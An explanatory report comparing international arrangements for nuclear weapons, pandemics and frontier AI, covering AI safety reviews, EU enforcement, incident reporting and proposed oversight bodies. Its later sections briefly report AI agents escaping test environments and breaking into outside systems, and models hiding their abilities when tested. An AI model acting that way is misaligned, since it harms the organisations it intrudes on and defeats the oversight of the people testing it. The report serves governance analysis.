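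Checks on whether countries comply are also weak. The 2005 Regulations gave countries until 2012 to build basic systems for detecting and handling outbreaks, and let them assess themselves. By late 2014, only about a third had told WHO they had done so. Outside assessments can mislead too. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19.

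The United States, WHO's largest funder, left in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice, and Argentina has also said it will leave. A country outside WHO can still report outbreaks, but its departure leaves WHO with less money to help poorer countries detect them.

### The checklist applied

| Function | Spread of nuclear weapons | Use of nuclear weapons | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Inspectors' reports | Old; a UN panel reports in 2027 | Outbreak reports and genetic data, sometimes late |
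| Trigger for alarm | Finding by the IAEA's Board | Each government's own warning system | Declaration by the Director-General |
| Binding duties | Strong for countries without weapons | Few; no limits on the largest arsenals | Notify WHO and build basic systems |
| Checking | Inspections, cameras and seals | Mostly national intelligence and satellites | Mostly self-assessment |
| Means to respond | Sanctions, subject to a veto | Hotlines and deterrence | Non-binding advice, voluntary aid and vaccines |

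The 2023 statement compared AI with nuclear war, but the nuclear system is best developed for limiting the spread of weapons. The arrangements for preventing their use are much less developed and became weaker in 2026. For pandemics, the mechanism for raising the alarm is the strongest part, while the duties and the checks on compliance are modest. Neither danger has all five functions in place, even though both have been acknowledged priorities for decades.

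### What came first

| Alarm | Agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera spreads across Europe, early 1830s | First lasting sanitary convention, 1892 | About 60 years |
| Atomic bombings, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | More than 24 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Convention on reporting nuclear accidents in force, October 1986 | 6 months |
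| SARS reported, February 2003 | Revised Health Regulations in force, June 2007 | More than 4 years |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Amended Health Regulations in force, September 2025 | More than 5 years |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Not in force after almost 7 years |

A disaster or near miss came before every one of these agreements, but how long they took depended on other factors. Agreement on cholera was slow because governments lacked shared evidence about how the disease spread. Governments had a detailed plan for controlling nuclear weapons within a year of Hiroshima, but the superpowers had no common interest in an agreement until both feared that many more countries would get the bomb. By then the IAEA had been inspecting plants for several years, so the treaty could rely on an existing inspection system.

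The quickest agreements were narrow and required little of the parties. A hotline, for example, doesn't require anyone to give up weapons. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to report accidents that could send radiation across borders, because all of them wanted to know about such accidents. The Pandemic Agreement is slower partly because it would move vaccines and money from some countries to others.

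The table includes only dangers that led to an agreement, or nearly did, so it makes success look more likely than it is. It also leaves out agreements that didn't follow a disaster. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. In 1972 they joined other countries in banning biological weapons, with no inspectors to enforce the ban. As far as anyone knows, every country has kept to the orbital ban. But the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them, which employed tens of thousands of people.

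Neither superpower gave up much by keeping its promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because missiles on the ground did the same job more cheaply. The Soviet Union broke its promise not to make biological weapons. Its leaders apparently believed that secret weapons would give them an advantage, and nobody had the right to inspect their laboratories. A promise that nobody can check can therefore last if cheating brings little advantage. Limits on advanced AI would be harder to maintain without inspections, because a country or company that broke them could gain a great deal.

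## What has been set up for AI

The head of WHO can declare an international emergency over a disease, but nobody has the equivalent power for AI. Governments have done more on the other four functions on the checklist, most of all on shared evidence.

### Two scientific reviews

Two groups of scientists now review the evidence on AI for governments. The older group writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and whose second edition came out in February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it brings and ways to manage them. Governments nominate advisers, but Bengio and other independent experts write the text, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

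The UN General Assembly created the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its mandate is "strictly scientific" and non-political, according to *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* from the UN Innovation Network. The 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

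The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). When the preliminary report came out, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His statement describes a lack of proof that AI is safe, which does not help an official who has to choose a likelihood band.

The two reviews differ mainly in breadth and in who backs them. The safety report concentrates on risk and depends on the governments that joined the AI summits, so it could end if they lost interest. The UN panel covers seven fields, including security, health, jobs, human rights and child safety. Its mandate comes from a body in which every country has a vote, so even a minister whose country did not attend the Bletchley summit has a stake in its findings. The drawback of that breadth is that catastrophic risk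 has to share the panel's time with many other subjects.

Neither group can enter a data centre or order a company to hand over test results. The IAEA's inspectors weigh plutonium themselves, while the scientists who review AI have to rely on published research and whatever companies choose to disclose. Their evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 safety report used evidence from before December 2025, so it could not cover the incidents of the following summer. The UN panel is trying to stay current by publishing short briefs between its main reports.

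### The Global Dialogue

The UN's new forum for discussing this evidence, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

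The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, which commits nobody to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views coming together:

- AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects on society.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills.
- AI must respect human rights, and children especially need protection.
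- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions testing frontier models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control, although the programme included a discussion of safe and secure AI. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, led that discussion with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. In Finlay (2026), *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, they complain that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them have "no structured way to talk to one another".

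They want the UN panel's findings to have a formal route into the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. They also want a common safety baseline, built from existing texts such as the companies' Seoul commitments and the technical standards engineers already use. Using existing texts would be quicker than writing new ones, but most of them are voluntary, and combining them would not make them binding.

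The countries at the Dialogue's first meeting were never likely to agree on much, because about two-thirds of them were new to the subject. The Dialogue is valuable for now because it includes nearly everyone, but it meets for only two days a year and can't make rules.

### Testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and others followed. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed a network to compare methods and run joint tests. China is not a member, although it has its own testing centres.

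The institutes mostly depend on agreements with companies. A company lets government testers use a model, sometimes before release and without its usual filters, and the testers report what they find. This gives the testers information that no outside scientist has. But the company can usually refuse, allow too little time for a thorough test, or release the model whatever the results. Most AI testers have nobody to report a refusal to, whereas nuclear inspectors can report to the IAEA's Board when a government turns them away.

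The EU is the main exception. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and, if necessary, access to models. Its AI Office does this work with a small staff. Before the powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Access is also of limited use if the tests are poor. In May 2026 researchers met in Singapore to agree on which problems in AI safety most need work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several government institutes, all in a personal capacity.

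The Singapore researchers divide the work into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and making society more resilient. They made resilience a separate area for the first time because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It includes repairing software flaws faster, screening DNA orders and sharing reports of serious cyber incidents.

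For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities. Another priority is checking the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI, since people may struggle to understand that oversight. They also call for secure places to run tests. An exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute showed why that matters when a model broke into real systems.

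The Singapore Consensus shows that American and Chinese researchers can agree on a detailed agenda. Agreement was fairly easy because sharing this kind of research gives away little of a company's or country's competitive advantage. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better science will therefore not be enough unless companies are also obliged to apply it.

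### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed binding duties on frontier AI. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

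That threshold is easy to check against a company's records, but it measures how much effort went into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. Training methods keep improving, so a model below the threshold may soon be able to do what only models above it could do before. The Commission can add such a model to the class, but it must first identify the model.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the buildings that house it, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. It requires signatories to assess four risks, including loss of control and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

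The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, ask for changes, restrict the model's sale in the EU and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. For a company racing to release its next model, losing European customers may matter more than the fine.

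The EU can't stop a company from training a dangerous model in California if the company never sells it in Europe. The AI Act also doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Other laws

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed under President Biden. Signing alone creates few duties, because the treaty binds only countries that ratify it. Those countries must make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. But the treaty does not cover national defence, gives countries wide freedom over how to treat private companies, and has no inspectors.

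The United States has no federal law of this kind. Members of Congress have put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, another would set no binding federal safety standards, and the third would place government evaluators inside the companies. For now, the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. These include a code of conduct that technology executives accepted at a meeting with Trump in September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

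China requires companies to register public chatbots and put them through a security assessment. These rules deal mainly with what a chatbot may write and less with whether people could lose control of it.

### Who hears about an incident

An alarm system needs reports, and several governments now require them. The table shows the main reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice and in two American states.

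| Place | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU | Serious cyber security breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if urgent |
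| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |

These deadlines are reasonably short, but the definitions leave gaps. Suppose an AI agent escapes a company's test, enters a hospital's network, copies some files and leaves without harming a patient. California counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. The EU's code would probably treat the break-in as a serious breach, but only some companies have signed it.

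Under the health rules, by contrast, a government may have to report an unusual outbreak before anyone has died. An equivalent AI rule would cover near misses. Guterres has asked for more openness about both near misses and serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The authority that receives a report mostly decides what happens next. The AI Office can demand more information or use its other powers. California's emergency office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies. No international body collects the reports, decides whether several of them point to the same danger, or warns other countries.

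The EU's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts separate from the UN panel, is the closest thing to an official alarm for AI. It can alert the AI Office if a model poses a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers but doesn't have to. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether AI systems might soon improve themselves. Such a meeting resembles one held by WHO's Emergency Committee, except that nobody can turn the panel's advice into a worldwide declaration.

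### The Commission's first case

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission's response is the first real test of its new powers.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early September the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to developers it did not name. It asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access outside testers get, whether companies follow those testers' advice, and how they monitor models after release.

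In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins and whether any victims were in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

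Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover the break-ins. But the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies' legal position would be weaker if the models involved were already on sale in Europe.

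If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, Europe's strictest AI law does not cover the stage at which these incidents occurred. A research exemption makes sense for a university experiment that stays in its laboratory, but less so for an agent with internet access, which can harm outsiders before anyone has decided to sell it.

The case also shows that enforcing a law is different from responding to an emergency. Five months from disclosure to a possible investigation is not slow for a regulator, particularly one that had no enforcement powers until August, but it would be far too slow if an agent were still spreading. The Commission is trying to find out whether two companies broke the rules, which does little to help a hospital in another country that needs to know today how to keep such an agent out.

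### Stopping a system that is already loose

Most practical means of response are in private hands. The developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, and the victim can disconnect its network. Governments can help through their cyber security teams, though poor countries have few of them. The United States and China also have their new incident channel. None of these measures can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

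Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants more power for countries that only buy AI. She agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said the switch should be a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

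A switch of this kind would help if a model Barbados was using began to fail, but it wouldn't stop an agent running in another country from breaking into a Barbadian bank. To stop that, the government would need the developer's cooperation, and small countries have little to bargain with. Liability could give companies a reason to take more care everywhere, but someone would first have to prove whose agent did the damage.

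The Commission also plans to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing how AI can protect sectors such as energy, finance and health, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

### The Bridgetown proposal

Mottley was speaking at a summit on AI safety that her government and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres used it to call on countries to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight". It would contain:

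- shared safety measures and common ways of testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for openness
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that can't yet put these into practice

His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill was more modest about its legal force. Three days earlier he had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described a framework that countries could use to build their own systems for AI safety, as Global Issues reported. A country without a testing institute could apply the common methods to the models its hospitals buy instead of inventing its own tests, and companies would not face different tests in every country.

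A treaty would take years to ratify, and the United States opposes global rules on AI. A voluntary framework can start without American approval. Still, it is hard to see how oversight could be independent if companies and countries could refuse it.

Guterres seems to want more than a voluntary guide. The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard (quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Regulators in those fields can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or close a reactor, but Gill describes no power to withdraw an AI model.

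The deadline is also uncertain. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom members had not yet chosen, will have to do the persuading. The summit was not meant to negotiate a text and left out military uses of AI. Its Call to Action is mainly a request for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI skills and computing power in poorer countries. That could help those countries test the models they use but would do little to restrain the developers of the most capable models.

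### An institution that could verify and convene

The institution that September's Call for Control asked UN members to explore would go further than the Bridgetown proposal, because it could bring states together when a model passed an agreed level of capability. In practice, that might work as follows:

1. States agree on a threshold, such as the ability to disable a power grid without human help.
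2. Tests by a developer or an institute show that a new model can do this.
3. The developer tells the institution within a fixed time.
4. Independent testers repeat the tests.
5. The institution calls the states together, and they decide whether the developer must add safeguards, delay the release or stop.

Only the second step happens regularly today, and it could fail if a model hides its abilities during the test. The procedure would still be an advance, because it would raise the alarm about an ability before anyone had used it to cause harm. The fifth step is the hardest. If states meet without having agreed in advance what to do, they may still be arguing when the company releases the model.

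Scientists had earlier proposed a more decentralised version. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, would have national authorities agree on tripwires, incident reports and emergency plans. Developers would have to make a strong case that any model above a set threshold was safe before deploying it. Countries would keep control of their own companies, which makes the idea easier to accept. But each country would have to trust the others' authorities, so the scientists also want independent research on ways to verify safety claims.

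### Borrowed designs

Most proposals for an international AI body copy an existing one. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an authority like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. Of the proposals, this one deals most fully with how to check compliance. The main objection is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers let it see only what they choose. An AI agency would have to begin with the countries that lead the field, and the United States and China have never accepted intrusive inspections on that basis.

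The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a less demanding model. Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The UN's AI panel already uses part of this design, but it plans to report every year, whereas a full set of climate reports takes about six years. The objection is that agreed evidence may change little. Global emissions have risen greatly since the climate panel published its first report in 1990.

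A UN agency sets aviation safety standards and audits national regulators, not individual airlines. The United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of those standards. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify countries and members would refuse AI products from any country without a certificate. At Bridgetown, Macron suggested a simpler rule that would require companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market.

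This gives companies a commercial reason to comply and doesn't require inspectors to enter anyone's laboratory. But it works only if buyers are willing to go without the product. A country can ban one foreign airline and still have plenty of others, while few countries could easily give up both American and Chinese AI. The EU could probably make a credible threat to ban them, but a small country like Barbados could not do so alone.

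*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a different approach, based on how governments have made some environmental treaties. They would quickly adopt a general treaty with shared aims, then add separate protocols on urgent problems such as public safety. Countries could agree on a protocol about incidents without first settling how to share AI's benefits.

The danger is that governments will agree on a general AI treaty quickly but take much longer to agree on the parts that would make it useful. They signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed two years later to cut the chemicals damaging it. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. Companies could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals fairly cheaply, while most of the world economy ran on fossil fuels. Rules on reporting AI incidents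 might come as quickly as the ozone cuts did, but limits on the most profitable AI models would probably be slow, like the climate targets.

### Nuclear, pandemic and AI arrangements compared

Governments built most of the AI arrangements within three and a half years of the 2023 statement. Three and a half years after Hiroshima, talks on controlling atomic energy had stalled and no international inspectorate existed. But the early work on AI has mostly produced reports, meetings and voluntary tests, which commit the leading powers to little. Except in the EU, outsiders have few rights to check what a frontier developer is doing.

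| Function | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Inspectors measure declared material; the last broad UN study of a war's effects dates from 1988 | Countries share outbreak reports and genetic data, sometimes late | Two expert reviews of published research, with no right to inspect companies |
| Trigger for alarm | The IAEA's Board finds a breach; each nuclear power watches for attacks | WHO's Director-General declares an emergency | EU experts can alert the AI Office; nobody can declare an international emergency |
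| Binding duties | Strong for countries without weapons, weak for those with them | Report possible emergencies and build basic health systems | EU rules for the most capable models; incident reports in some US states |
| Checking | Inspections, cameras and seals; none for the largest arsenals | Mostly self-assessment | Mostly voluntary access for testers; compulsory access in the EU |
| Means to respond | Sanctions, subject to a veto; hotlines; deterrence | Non-binding advice, voluntary aid and vaccines | EU fines and sales limits; shutdown by the developer; a new US–China channel |
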